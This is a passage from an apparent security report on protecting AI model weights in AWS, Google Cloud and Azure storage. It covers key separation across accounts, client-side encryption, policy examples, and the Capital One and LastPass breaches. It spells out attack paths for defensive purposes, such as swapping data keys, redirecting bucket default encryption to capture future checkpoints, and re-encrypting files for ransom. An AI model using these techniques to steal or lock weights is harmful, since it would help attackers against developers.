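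4. Azure Storage decrypts the file and sends the plaintext to the server.

As on Google Cloud, the reader needs no permission to use the key. Keeping the vault in another tenant doesn't change this, because the managed identity still unwraps the key for every permitted reader.

### What a separate key account adds on Google Cloud and Azure

On these two clouds, anyone with permission to read the file can, in effect, also decrypt it. Moving the keys to a separate account doesn't add a second check on the reader, but it does give the developer two other things.

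Keeping the key in a separate account lets its administrator cut off access to the weights without the cooperation of the account that stores them. If the administrator disables the key, Azure Storage rejects every user's attempts to read or copy the files, including those from the developer's own inference servers. On AWS, the administrator can instead remove a single compromised role from the key policy and leave the others working. Disabling the key doesn't protect the files from destruction. Google Cloud says that someone with sufficient storage permission can still delete them, and Microsoft doesn't list deletion among the operations that fail.

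The separate account can also log the use of the key. Because the storage service makes the request, the log records the service's identity, not that of the person or program that asked for the file. Investigators would also need the storage service's logs to find out who read the weights.

An administrator of the weights account may even be able to take away the power to revoke access. Microsoft lets customers switch an Azure storage account to a Microsoft-managed key at any time. If an attacker makes that switch while the vault still allows unwrapping, disabling the customer's key afterwards won't lock the files. A built-in Azure policy can require customer-managed keys, and it protects best if the developer sets it at a level above the weights subscription, where the subscription's administrators can't remove it.

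### Encrypting weights before they reach storage

With client-side encryption, the machine that loads the weights downloads ciphertext and calls the KMS directly to unwrap the data key. The KMS then checks that machine's identity, regardless of which cloud stores the file. A developer on Google Cloud or Azure can use client-side encryption to add this second check, which the storage service doesn't make.

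The drawback is that anyone with permission to read the file can copy the ciphertext and keep it. If they gain permission to use the wrapping key a year later, they need only the data keys to decrypt their copy, even if they have lost access to the storage. Re-encrypting the stored files under a new key doesn't protect earlier copies unless the developer also destroys the old wrapping key.

The developer also needs software that can read encrypted weights. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *CryptoTensors* that existing model formats have little or no support for this, and they built a format that supports it. Their format extends Safetensors, a widely used file format that the company Hugging Face developed for model weights. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix) with its name, shape and position in the file. A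 program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs, which would be impossible if the whole file were encrypted.

CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor with its own data key. A master key wraps (encrypts) the data keys, and the header stores the wrapped keys. This adds only about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor. However, the readable header reveals much of the model's architecture through the names and shapes of the tensors.

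Loading a file works as follows:

1. The loading software reads the header, fetches a public key from the place the header names, and uses it to verify the developer's signature on the header.
2. It checks a policy inside the file, which might allow only certain devices.
3. It requests the master key from the source named in the header, such as a local file or a key broker, a server that releases keys under set conditions. The broker verifies the signature and checks a second policy, possibly against attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which machine and code are running.
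4. The broker sends the master key. The software unwraps a tensor's data key when a program first needs that tensor, decrypts the tensor and keeps it in memory.

The last step differs significantly from a cloud KMS, which never releases the wrapping key. An attacker who takes over a machine that has received the master key can unwrap every data key under it, including those for other files, and the broker's log won't show it. A developer could instead have a KMS unwrap the data keys, but each load of Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, would then take 707 requests, one for each tensor. Zhu and colleagues assume that the broker is trustworthy, and their paper doesn't cover how to protect it or distribute keys. So the format makes it possible to check the reader, but it doesn't settle who should control the keys.

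### What decryption costs

Zhu and colleagues tested the format with Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running models. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion parameters and takes up about 65 gigabytes.

| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary file | Encrypted file |
|---|---|---|
| Loading time in Transformers | 21 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Loading time in vLLM | 7.6 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Output in Transformers, tokens per second | 10.3 | 10.4 |
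| Output in vLLM, tokens per second | 43.1 | 42.9 |

Once loaded, the model runs as fast as before because the software decrypts each tensor only once. Loading is much slower, but decryption causes little of the slowdown. Decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds needed to load a tensor of about 300 megabytes. Almost all the rest was spent copying the data and passing it to Python, which better software could reduce. Peak memory use during loading also roughly tripled in one test.

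The comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown a developer would see in the cloud. The researchers stored the models on a hard drive, and no hard drive can read 65 gigabytes in 7.6 seconds, so the files must already have been in the server's memory. A machine that downloads weights over a network has to wait for the download with or without encryption.

One machine would need nearly an hour to load a 2-terabyte encrypted model at the vLLM rate in the table, or about six minutes at the speed of the decryption step alone. A model of that size normally runs on several machines, and each could decrypt its own share.

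Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only the sensitive tensors to save time. When they encrypted a randomly chosen tenth of the tensors in an 8-billion-parameter model, saving the model took about 5% longer. They measured time and memory but didn't test whether a thief could repair or use the remaining nine-tenths. For a frontier model, the time saved is too small to justify leaving any of the weights in plaintext.

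### Swapping the data key

An intruder who can write to the bucket but can't decrypt might try to change which weights a server loads. Modern encryption normally detects altered files. With some common methods, however, a person can prepare a ciphertext that decrypts without error under two different keys, producing different contents with each. Key commitment prevents this by tying each ciphertext to a single key.

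*Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (AWS, 2025) reports that AWS's client-side S3 encryption libraries for Java, Go, .NET, C++, PHP and Ruby lacked key commitment. The problem affects developers who store the wrapped data key in a separate "instruction file" instead of the encrypted file's metadata. An attacker could replace that key with another.

OSV's *GHSA-x44p-gvrj-pj2r* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists two requirements for the attack: permission to upload a new instruction file, and the ability to create a second data key that decrypts the existing file into contents the attacker wants. It rates the severity as medium, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The flaw could therefore cause a server to load weights that the developer never approved, but it doesn't help anyone steal weights.

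The second condition is very hard to meet for a file that someone else encrypted. The more plausible attacker is an insider who creates the encrypted file so that it decrypts to different contents under two different data keys. Reviewers could then test a harmless model, and the insider could later swap the data key so that the same file decrypts to the other contents. AWS has released new major versions that write files with key commitment, which ties each file to a single data key, and says there is no workaround for the old versions.

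A related flaw in AWS's general encryption library for Python became public in April 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-6550* (2026) describes how an attacker with access to the same machine could use a shared key cache to get around the library's key commitment rules. AWS fixed the flaw in versions 3.3.1 and 4.0.5.

A developer can also guard against swapped keys by signing the weights. The signature in CryptoTensors covers the wrapped data keys, so replacing one would invalidate the signature. But the header also contains the location of the public key that verifies the signature. An intruder who can rewrite the whole file could point it to their own key, so the loading software should accept only signing keys the developer has approved in advance.

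## Can an attacker in the weights account read the weights?

Suppose that an attacker has gained full administrative control of the weights account. They can change every policy in it, create new identities, take over existing ones and start machines, but they control nothing outside the account. A developer who keeps the keys in a separate account expects this attacker to fail. The reasoning has five premises:

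1. Every copy of the weights in the account depends on a wrapping key in the key account.
2. Reading a file takes permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file.
3. No identity that the attacker can take over has permission to use the key.
4. The attacker can't change the key policy or obtain a grant.
5. The account contains no plaintext weights and no usable data keys.

Therefore the attacker can't read the weights.

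The argument is valid, but one exception to any premise is enough to let the attacker read the weights. The premises also have to stay true for as long as the attacker is in the account, including for any checkpoints the developer saves during that time.

### Copies under other keys

After a few months in the cloud, a model usually exists in more places than the bucket the inference servers load it from. The weights account may also contain older versions of the files, disk snapshots, backups and replicas, each of which can have a different key.

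Backups are the easiest to overlook. AWS Backup, AWS's central backup service, encrypts the backup of an S3 bucket with the key of the vault that stores it. According to AWS, this key can differ from the one used for the original files. A developer could encrypt the weights with a well-guarded key in the key account, turn on nightly backups, and so create a second copy encrypted with a key that administrators of the weights account can use. By default, disk snapshots instead use the same key as the disk, or are unencrypted if the disk was unencrypted.

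The remedy is to search the account for files that aren't under the right key. S3's tool for bulk operations can list files by encryption type and by the full name of their KMS key. AWS also has a tool that detects unencrypted backups, but it won't flag a backup encrypted under the wrong key, so someone has to check the key of each vault as well. These checks should also cover compressed versions of the model.

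Files under the wrong key then need a new one. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) introduced an operation that does this for whole buckets without copying the data. According to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*, S3 re-encrypts only the data key, so the change typically takes milliseconds however large the file is. The operation has some awkward limits for this purpose:

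- It changes only the current version of a file, unless the request names an older version.
- It fails on files under Object Lock, an S3 feature that prevents deletion for a set period.
- By default, the new key must belong to the account that owns the bucket. To use a key in another account of the same organization, the developer has to ask AWS Support first.

AWS mentions no such exception for keys outside the organization. A developer whose key account is in a different organization should therefore expect to copy the files under the new key and delete the old versions.

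### Where read permission is enough

The second premise is true of S3 with customer managed keys, but false of server-side encryption on Google Cloud and Azure, which don't check whether the reader may use the key. An administrator of the weights account can give themselves any storage role, so on these two clouds the argument fails however strict the key policy is.

Client-side encryption restores the premise on any cloud. The rest of the argument assumes either that or S3 with customer managed keys.

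### Roles in the weights account that can decrypt

An attacker with administrator access to the weights account can decide who assumes the roles in it. If the key policy lets any of those roles decrypt, the attacker can decrypt too. Developers create such a role because some routine job needs it.

One such job is replication, which S3 doesn't do by default for files under KMS keys, according to AWS's *Replicating encrypted objects (SSE-S3, SSE-KMS, DSSE-KMS, SSE-C)*. A developer who switches it on must let the replication role decrypt with the original key and encrypt with the key for the copies. If the original key belongs to another account, its owner must grant the decrypt permission to the account that owns the role. AWS recommends narrowing these permissions with conditions, and its sample policy lets the role decrypt only through S3, and only files in one part of one bucket. These conditions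 limit the damage from a mistake but do little against an administrator of the weights account, who can read the same files through S3 as that role or change where the copies go.

Backup raises the same problem. The UK National Archives explains in its backup documentation that AWS Backup re-encrypts some types of data during the backup job, so the backup role in the same account must be able to decrypt the source. AWS says the policy for a key used by AWS Backup must, at minimum, allow creating grants, generating data keys and decrypting. Its sample policy gives these permissions to the whole account, which is reasonable for a payroll database but not for model weights.

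The only dependable fix is to give no identity in the weights account permission to decrypt. Naming a single role in the key policy instead of the whole account isn't enough, because the attacker can take over that role.

Replication and backup can still work under that rule if the developer encrypts the files on the client side, before they reach the bucket. The replication and backup roles then copy only ciphertext. They may need permission to use the key for any encryption the storage service adds, but they never need the key that protects the weights. If the developer uses S3's own encryption instead, a job in the workload account can write the second copy.

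Even brief permission to decrypt can give an attacker lasting access to the weights. The S3 operation that changes a file's key requires permission to decrypt with the old key, and by default it accepts only new keys from the bucket owner's account. This default makes it harder to switch files to a key in the key account, but apparently doesn't prevent switching them back to a key in the weights account. An attacker with temporary decryption rights could do that for all 4,000 files, and removing the attacker from the original key policy would then not cut off their access. Object Lock blocks this, and S3 can log each change.

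The attacker may also be able to take over identities outside the weights account. For example, a role in the workload account might trust an identity in the weights account so that a script can move finished models into production. The key policy would still look correct, because it names only roles in the workload account. A reviewer therefore also has to check who can assume each role the policy names.

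### Key policies and grants

The fourth premise is the strongest, because AWS never accepts a change to a key policy from another account. Grants are the exception that needs attention, because AWS Backup's minimum permissions and the console's settings for outside accounts both include permission to create them.

An attacker could also reach the key policy through the people and programs that administer the key account. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, when a program creates a key without specifying a policy, KMS gives the key's account full access to it. Any administrator in that account can then use IAM policies to grant permission to decrypt. The weights account still can't use the key, but more people's credentials would give an attacker access to it. The console's standard permissions for key administrators also contain wildcards, so administrators can automatically use new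 operations that AWS adds to KMS. Listing the permitted operations one by one is safer for a weights key.

Programs that set up accounts need the same scrutiny. AWS's *Administrative role* explains that Landing Zone Accelerator, a tool for configuring many accounts at once, uses a role with administrative privileges to manage resources across them. If the tool manages the weights account and the key account, anyone who controls the tool controls both accounts.

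### Plaintext in the weights account

Keeping the keys in a separate account doesn't protect the weights if a machine in the weights account decrypts them. A machine might do this to convert checkpoints to another file format, compress them or run a quick test on them. The decrypted weights are then in its memory, and often on a temporary disk, where an administrator of the account can read them. A cached data key is just as useful to an attacker and much easier to copy out of the account.

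These jobs belong in the workload account. The weights account then needs no machines, so the appearance of one is a good reason to raise an alarm. An attacker can still start a machine there, but this matters little because a new machine has no permission to use the key.

### The three-account arrangement

Put together, the remedies lead to an arrangement with three accounts, run by different people:

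- **The weights account** has the buckets and nothing else. No role in it appears in the key policy.
- **The key account** has the wrapping key. Its administrators can manage the key but have no access to the buckets.
- **The workload account** has the machines that train and run the model. Its roles can read the files and use the key, and no other account's roles can do both.

An intruder who controls only the weights account gets ciphertext, or errors if S3 does the decrypting. One who controls only the key account can change the key policy but has no files to decrypt. Google Cloud recommends the same separation in its version of this design, where the security team that runs the key project can't access the projects with the data.

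The drawback is that all the danger moves to the workload account. This is usually the busiest of the three, with many engineers and a lot of outside software, so it may well be the easiest to break into. A developer can reduce the exposure by splitting the account. Inference servers could have their own account that few people can enter, and experiments on smaller models could run in another that has no access to the weights key.

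### Rules the weights account can't edit

An arrangement like this tends to weaken over time, for example when someone adds a backup role to the key policy to clear an error message. AWS organizations can prevent this with two kinds of policy set above the individual accounts. A service control policy (SCP) limits what the identities in an account can do, and a resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone can do to the resources in an account. Securosis, a security research firm, points out that a local administrator can't override an RCP.

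AWS gives an example that stops all identities outside the organization from using its keys. The version below is stricter. The developer would attach it to the key account, and it reserves decryption for the workload account, 444455556666:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "DecryptOnlyFromWorkloadAccount",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:ReEncryptFrom"],
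      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringNotEquals":
        {"aws:PrincipalAccount": "444455556666"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

With this rule in place, adding a role from the weights account to the key policy or giving it a grant has no effect. The second action in the list covers moving a data key from this wrapping key to another. The rule doesn't give the workload account any permissions, so those still have to come from the key policy and the role's IAM policy. A service that decrypts under its own identity would probably need an exception.

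SCPs on the weights account can add a second barrier by blocking its identities from decrypting with any KMS key, starting machines, or changing the encryption settings of buckets. They should also block the account from leaving the organization, because the organization's rules no longer apply to an account that leaves. AWS applies such a rule, called "BlockOrgEscape", to some accounts whose policies it manages for customers. For the key account, AWS suggests denying changes to key policies unless the person making them has signed in with multi-factor authentication.

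These rules have gaps. RCPs don't cover AWS managed keys, which is one more reason not to encrypt weights with them. AWS explains that RCPs also don't protect resources in the management account, the account from which a customer runs its organization. SCPs have no effect on that account's users and roles either, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. Keys and weights should therefore never be kept in the management account.

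### Which attackers can read the weights

The table applies the argument to five attackers under three arrangements. It assumes S3 with customer managed keys and different administrators for each account. The inference servers in the workload account can decrypt the weights under every arrangement, because they need them to run the model.

| Can this attacker read the weights? | Keys in the weights account | Key account, with decrypt rights in the weights account too | Key account, with decrypt rights only in the workload account |
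|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of files, with no permission to use the key | No | No | No |
| Administrator of the weights account | Yes, by giving themselves permission | Yes, by taking over a role that can decrypt | No |
| Intruder in the workload account who controls an inference server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator of the whole organization | Yes | Yes | Yes, by entering the workload account |
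| Insider at the cloud provider | Depends on the provider's own controls | Depends on the provider's own controls | Depends on the provider's own controls |

Moving the keys to a separate account stops only one of the five attackers from reading the weights, and only if the developer also removes every decryption right from the weights account. If those rights remain, the same attackers can read the weights as before. The key account still has some value in that case, because its administrators can cut off access and its logs are out of the attacker's reach.

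A customer-managed key in the weights account already stops someone who can only read files. With server-side encryption on Google Cloud and Azure, the first two answers become "yes" under all three arrangements.

Keeping the keys in the weights account does not reliably protect the weights from that account's administrator, even when the key policy excludes the administrator. AWS states that nobody, including the key's creator and the account's root user, has any permission to a key unless a policy or grant allows it. But cloudonaut warns that an administrator of the same account can sometimes regain control of a key through AWS's recovery process. Access is more direct on Google Cloud, which says the Owner role on a project includes permission both to administer its keys and to use them.

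#### The organization's administrator

When a customer creates an account in the AWS Organizations console, AWS adds a role called OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which has full administrative permissions in the new account. Users in the management account who have permission to assume this role can therefore administer a key account created this way as soon as it exists.

An account that joins the organization by invitation doesn't have this role unless someone creates it. That removes the default way in, but probably not every way, because AWS's central sign-on service can also create roles in member accounts.

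When stronger isolation matters, AWS recommends storing the keys that protect backups in an account in a different organization. Doing the same with the key for model weights prevents the main organization's administrator from changing the key policy, but they can still enter the workload account and use the Inference role, which the key policy allows to decrypt. The answer in the table becomes "no" only if the workload account is also outside their control. Most developers will find it more practical to give very few people access to the management account. AWS also lets developers require a second authentication factor for the powerful role, or restrict it to certain network addresses.

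#### The provider's insider

Keeping the keys in a separate account adds no protection against a sufficiently privileged employee of the cloud provider, because the boundary between accounts exists only in the provider's software. AWS uses the same measures in every account to keep its operators from seeing plaintext keys. The weights are also in plaintext inside S3 while it decrypts a file, and in the inference servers' memory while the model runs. A key manager outside the cloud keeps the wrapping key from the provider, but the inference servers still need the plaintext weights.

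### Checkpoints that don't exist yet

An attacker with administrator access to the weights account may be able to read future checkpoints even if they can't read the existing ones. An administrator controls the bucket's default encryption and could change it to one they can decrypt. AWS's *Setting default server-side encryption behavior for Amazon S3 buckets* explains that the new setting applies to any upload that doesn't specify its own encryption. The training job may keep uploading checkpoints without any error, and within a few weeks the attacker could have the finished model without ever using the original key.

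How easily this works depends on the new default. One option is for the attacker to create a new KMS key in the weights account. Whoever creates a key sets its policy, so the attacker can allow the training role to use it. But the training role also needs an IAM policy in its own account that covers the new key. The upload succeeds if that policy uses an asterisk to cover every key, but if it lists only the correct key by its full name, the upload fails and someone investigates.

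The attacker's other option is to switch the bucket to keys that S3 manages. The training role needs no key permission for this, and anyone who can read the file gets plaintext. A carefully written IAM policy in the workload account doesn't help.

Several defenses work, and some are much better than others:

- **Encrypting before the upload.** The training job gets its data key directly from the key account, so nothing in the weights account can influence which key protects the checkpoint. This is the most complete remedy.
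- **Naming the key in every upload.** S3 then ignores the bucket's default. The developer has to make sure that every program that writes checkpoints does this.
- **An organization-wide rule.** An SCP can require KMS encryption for uploads, according to AWS, and an RCP on the weights account could require the specific key. A bucket policy can express the same requirement, but the attacker can edit it.
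- **Checking afterwards.** S3 reports how it encrypted a file in its response to the upload. A training job can compare that with what it expected and stop if they differ.

Logs help with the last of these. AWS records each change to a bucket's default encryption, and the log entry for an upload shows whether the encryption came from the default or from the request. Since the attacker administers the weights account, the developer should send these logs to another account. S3 doesn't check that the key in a new default exists, so a typing error can look much like an attack and may go unnoticed until the next upload fails.

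Google Cloud's organization policies offer a remedy. One constraint blocks new files and buckets that have no customer-managed key, and prevents anyone from removing such a key from existing ones. Another limits the choice of keys to certain projects. In Google's example, everything in Cloud Storage in one project must use keys from another, as a weights project would use keys from a key project. Google enforces the rule on each file separately from the bucket's default. The rule covers only new resources and changes of key, so older files need a separate check.

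The rule doesn't stop an administrator of the weights project from reading checkpoints, but it means the key project's administrators can still cut off access to them.

### Deleting, replacing and re-encrypting the weights

No arrangement of keys protects the files from damage by someone who can write to the bucket. An administrator of the weights account can delete all 4,000 files without decrypting any of them. In an article on ransomware in S3, the security company Trend Micro lists the conditions that let attackers make such damage permanent: no older versions of the files, no Object Lock, no second authentication factor for deletion, and overly broad write permissions.

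Keeping older versions won't stop an administrator, who can delete those too. Object Lock's compliance mode prevents anyone from deleting a protected version until its retention period ends. AWS Backup's logically air-gapped vaults also store backups in accounts that belong to the service, where nobody can alter them during the retention period. AWS says the backups remain recoverable even if an attacker compromises the customer's account. A developer can encrypt such a vault with a key from the key account, but can't change the key after creating the vault. The role that copies weights into the vault may again need permission to decrypt them, so client-side encryption helps here too.

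An attacker might instead lock the weights and demand a ransom. With S3's own encryption, this requires permission to decrypt, because S3 has to decrypt the file or its data key before it can encrypt it again. The three-account arrangement therefore prevents this form of the attack, though an attacker who can delete files has little need for it. With client-side encryption, the attacker can download the ciphertext, encrypt it a second time under their own key and delete the original. The developer still has the original keys, but they can't remove the attacker's layer of encryption.

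One way to do this is to use an S3 feature that lets the caller supply an encryption key with each request. AWS's *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types* (2025) announced a setting that disables the feature for a bucket. Because this is one of the bucket's encryption settings, an administrator of the weights account can turn the feature back on unless an SCP forbids it.

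An attacker could also copy the files and encrypt the copies with a KMS key in the attacker's own account. The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule for this, *AWS S3 Object Encryption Using External KMS Key*, which searches the logs every five minutes for files copied within a bucket using a key from an outside account. The three-account arrangement would cause false alerts, because the legitimate key also belongs to an outside account. A developer would have to exempt the key account from the rule to make the alerts useful.

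Replacing files can be worse than deleting them, because it may give the attacker the weights. Some older model file formats can contain code that runs when a machine loads the file. If an inference server loads such a file from the bucket, the attacker's code runs in the workload account, with the Inference role's permission to decrypt everything else. Formats such as Safetensors prevent this because they contain only data. Signing the weights also works, provided that the weights account cannot access the signing key. The server should also check that it has received the version it asked for, because an old checkpoint substituted for the current one still has a valid signature.

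## What breaches of encrypted cloud storage show

Thieves have read encrypted files in Amazon S3, stealing customer records from the bank Capital One in 2019 and from the password manager company LastPass in 2022. Court papers and regulators' reports describe which keys and permissions the thieves had. In both thefts, the third premise of the argument for separation, that the attacker can't take over any identity with permission to use the key, was false. In an extortion campaign that came to light in 2025, the attackers used their own encryption keys, so they didn't need to steal any.

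### Capital One: a role that could decrypt

In March 2019 an intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of it from credit card applications. The FBI agent Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, described three commands that the intruder used:

1. The first command passed through a misconfigured firewall to a server and obtained the credentials of a role. The role's name contained "WAF", the usual abbreviation for a web application firewall.
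2. The second used the role to list more than 700 buckets.
3. The third copied files from the buckets that the role had permission to read.

Capital One (2019) said that it encrypts its data as standard, but that the intruder's access "also enabled the decrypting of data". It didn't explain how, but two explanations fit the way S3 works. If S3 managed the keys, it would have decrypted each file for anyone with permission to read it. If Capital One managed the keys in AWS KMS, the role must have had permission to decrypt with them. Martini's account of the commands covers the role's access to buckets but doesn't mention keys.

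According to *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*, customers who sued made the broader claim that a role's credentials automatically decrypt any data the role is allowed to read, so that "one key unlocks both sets of doors". That is true of keys that S3 manages, but not of every customer managed key.

Leaving this role out of the key policy would have helped, even with the keys in the same account, because S3 would have returned errors instead of files. Moving the keys to another account wouldn't have helped if the key policy there still allowed the role to decrypt. The role doesn't seem to have needed the access. Martini reports that it didn't normally list buckets, and that between January and July 2019 it opened one of the stolen files only on the day of the theft. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes a letter in which AWS's security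 chief wrote that Capital One had set permissions "likely broader than intended".

A separate key account makes this kind of mistake less likely, because a second team has to add each role to the key policy and can ask why a firewall needs to read credit card applications. The benefit is modest, and it disappears if the second team approves every request.

The intruder also used the stolen credentials from outside Capital One's network. Martini traced commands to a commercial VPN service and to Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) says the copied data went to a server in the intruder's home. A policy that accepted requests only from the bank's own network would probably have blocked the intruder's requests. RAND suggests limiting how much data can be sent out from machines that hold weights, but such a limit on a server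 would not have stopped this copying, because the files came straight from S3.

Nobody at Capital One noticed the breach for almost four months, until a stranger emailed the bank about the leak in July. Part of the difficulty was that the intruder used a real role's credentials and so, according to the indictment, implicitly presented the copying as the work of a legitimate user. A log of key use has the same weakness, because it would have shown a permitted role decrypting files. Someone would have had to know that this role didn't normally do so.

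#### A second layer under other keys

Capital One had tokenized certain fields, especially Social Security numbers and account numbers, by replacing them with cryptographically generated substitutes. The keys that reverse tokenization were different from those that encrypted the files, and the intruder's role evidently couldn't use them. Capital One said that the tokenized data stayed protected and that the intruder got less than 1% of Social Security numbers.

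The Capital One intruder still got about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In 2021 the bank found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files. These numbers were presumably in places where the bank had not tokenized them. Capital One needed a year and a half of analysis to find the last of them, which suggests how hard it is to be sure that every copy of valuable data is under the right key. An AI developer with old checkpoints and forgotten backups has the same problem.

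Tokenization worked because many programs can process a credit card application without the real Social Security number. It has no direct equivalent for inference, because a server can't run a model while part of its weights are encrypted. For roles that only move or copy files, client-side encryption protects the weights in the same way.

### LastPass: four people with the missing key

In 2022 someone stole database backups that LastPass kept in S3. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the theft. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), LastPass had kept the keys apart from the data and from each other.

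LastPass encrypted the backups with its own key (the backup key), which it supplied to S3 instead of using a KMS. It stored the backup key in encrypted form alongside its source code, and kept the key that decrypts it in password vaults. This resembles envelope encryption, but anyone who opened the right vault could copy the decryption key, whereas a wrapping key in a KMS never leaves the service. A thief would also need an AWS access key, which is a login credential and doesn't encrypt anything.

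| What the thief needed | Where LastPass kept it | How the thief got it |
|---|---|---|
| The backup key, in encrypted form | A source code repository | First intrusion, through a developer's company laptop |
| The decryption key | The work vaults of four senior engineers | Second intrusion, through one engineer's home computer |
| An AWS access key | The same engineer's work vault | Second intrusion |

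The two intrusions overlapped:

- **11 August:** An alert led LastPass to the first intrusion. The thief had copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, including the encrypted backup key.
- **12 August:** An attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a program for streaming media. A keylogger then recorded the engineer's master password, and a stolen browser cookie got the attacker past the second authentication factor.
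- **16 to 18 August:** LastPass replaced its AWS access keys. It left the backup key alone, because it believed that the thief couldn't decrypt it.
- **20 August:** The attacker exported the contents of the engineer's work vault, with the decryption key and an AWS access key in it. (The ICO's notice also says, in one passage, that the attacker got into the vault on 12 August.)
- **22 September:** The copying of backups ended.

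Not having the keys therefore delayed the thief for about nine days after the first alert. The ICO had no proof that the same person or group carried out both intrusions, but it treated them as parts of one theft.

#### What separation contributed

The LastPass case supports separation in one respect. After the first intrusion, the thief had the backup key but couldn't use it because it was encrypted. If LastPass had left the key readable in its source code, that intrusion would have removed one of the obstacles.

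It is less clear how much the separation helped. The thief also lacked an AWS access key, and would have needed a second intrusion to get one even if the backups hadn't been encrypted. The access key and the decryption key were in the same vault, so anyone who broke in for one also got the other. Keeping the decryption key out of the source code may therefore not have made the thief do any extra work. The two keys would have been separate obstacles only if different people had held them.

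The case also shows that people with access to the keys become targets. My TechDecisions reports LastPass's explanation that the thief could have retrieved the decryption keys from only two places, a secured system that coordinated the backups or restricted folders that the four engineers used. The attacker targeted one engineer's home computer, which LastPass didn't manage. Having only four key holders reduces the number of people who can make a mistake, but it also narrows down whom an attacker needs to target.

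In the three-account arrangement, an attacker who took over a key administrator's account would still need access to the files. A KMS also limits how long stolen credentials are useful, because the developer can withdraw the credentials' permission to use the wrapping key. The LastPass thief had a copy of the key itself, which worked for as long as LastPass kept encrypting backups with it.

#### Nine days that LastPass could have used

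Storing the encryption keys separately delayed the attacker, but LastPass used that time to replace the wrong credentials, its AWS access keys. This achieved little because the attacker opened the engineer's vault two days later and apparently found a working access key there.

Replacing the backup key would probably have achieved more. According to *LastPass Technologies Canada ULC*, by Alberta's privacy regulator (OIPC Alberta), the thief copied five database backups dated from 20 August to 16 September, all created after LastPass discovered the first intrusion. If LastPass had started using a new backup key by 18 August, the thief's copy of the old key would not have opened any of them, and the thief would have had to get into the source code again for the new one. LastPass eventually replaced the key during a six-week rebuild of its development systems.

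It's easy to say this in hindsight, and the ICO accepts that the speed of the attack limited what LastPass could do. For model weights, it is safer to assume that anyone who steals a wrapped key will eventually unwrap it. If someone copies wrapped data keys, the developer should use a new wrapping key for the next checkpoints and stop the old one from unwrapping anything, without waiting for evidence that the attacker can use the old key.

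During the second intrusion at LastPass, the attacker imitated the engineer's normal activity, and AWS's monitoring raised no alert until 15 October, when the attacker tried an action that was unusual for the stolen identity. LastPass's security team didn't receive that alert until 2 November because of confusion over who should respond.

#### What the regulator penalized

The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 in November 2025 for letting senior engineers open their work vaults on personal devices and for letting employees link their work and personal vaults so that one master password opened both. The ICO thought requiring company devices would have made the second intrusion much less likely but not impossible, since the first one started on a company laptop.

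Both failings concern how people accessed the keys. The ICO didn't penalize LastPass for where it stored them, or for giving engineers a key they could copy. An AI developer could conclude from the fine that an attacker who compromises an administrator's computer can also compromise the key account.

#### The layer that LastPass couldn't decrypt

The stolen backups contained customers' password vaults, including those of about 1.2 million people in the UK. Each customer's device had encrypted the passwords before sending them to LastPass, using a key derived from a master password that LastPass never received. The thief therefore got the passwords only as ciphertext, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read them. Website addresses in the vaults were not encrypted this way, so the thief could read them, along with customers' email addresses.

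This was the strongest separation in the case, since no LastPass employee had the keys and so an attack on an employee could not expose them. But the thief can keep the ciphertext and go on guessing master passwords. LastPass slowed each guess by running the password through 100,100 rounds of computation by default, and has since raised the default to 600,000. A random 256-bit data key cannot feasibly be guessed, so weights encrypted with one would be safer than the vaults in this respect.

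Model weights would be less safe in another way, because an AI developer has to decrypt them to run the model, while LastPass can run its service without ever decrypting its customers' passwords.

### From customer records to weights

Two thefts of customer records are weak evidence about the security of model weights. They are also an unusual sample, because they became public after the thief had succeeded. An intruder who copies ciphertext but can't find the key is much less likely to appear in a court file or a regulator's report, so known breaches may make separating keys from data look less effective than it is. Undetected thefts would make it look more effective than it is, and Capital One's might have stayed undetected if a stranger hadn't written to the company.

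Disclosure rules also skew which breaches are reported. LastPass had to notify the UK Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of learning of the breach because the backups contained personal data. A developer that lost only weights might have no such duty under data protection law.

Model weights also differ from the data in these breaches in who needs to read them and how often. Many of a bank's programs have a reason to read customer records, so an overly broad permission is easy to miss. Only a few roles need to read a frontier model's weights, and its developer can review every role. But inference servers load the weights every day, so the decryption key has to stay in daily use. LastPass needed its backups only in an emergency and could have kept their key out of daily use.

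The method does carry over to model weights. Both thieves obtained valid credentials or keys and had S3 decrypt the data, so neither had to break a cipher. S3 would handle a request for weights the same way.

### Files locked with the attackers' keys

Attackers can also use encryption against the owner of the files. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025) described a campaign in which extortionists re-encrypted companies' files in S3 and demanded payment for the keys. They used the S3 feature that lets a caller supply the encryption key, which LastPass also used for its backups. The attackers needed a customer's credentials but did not exploit any flaw in AWS.

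The campaign appears to have been small. ITPro's *Hackers are turning Amazon S3 bucket encryption against customers* reports that Halcyon had identified two victims and that the attackers marked the files for deletion within seven days to pressure the owners. Halcyon knew of no way to recover the data without paying, but victims whose buckets kept older versions of files could restore them, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025).

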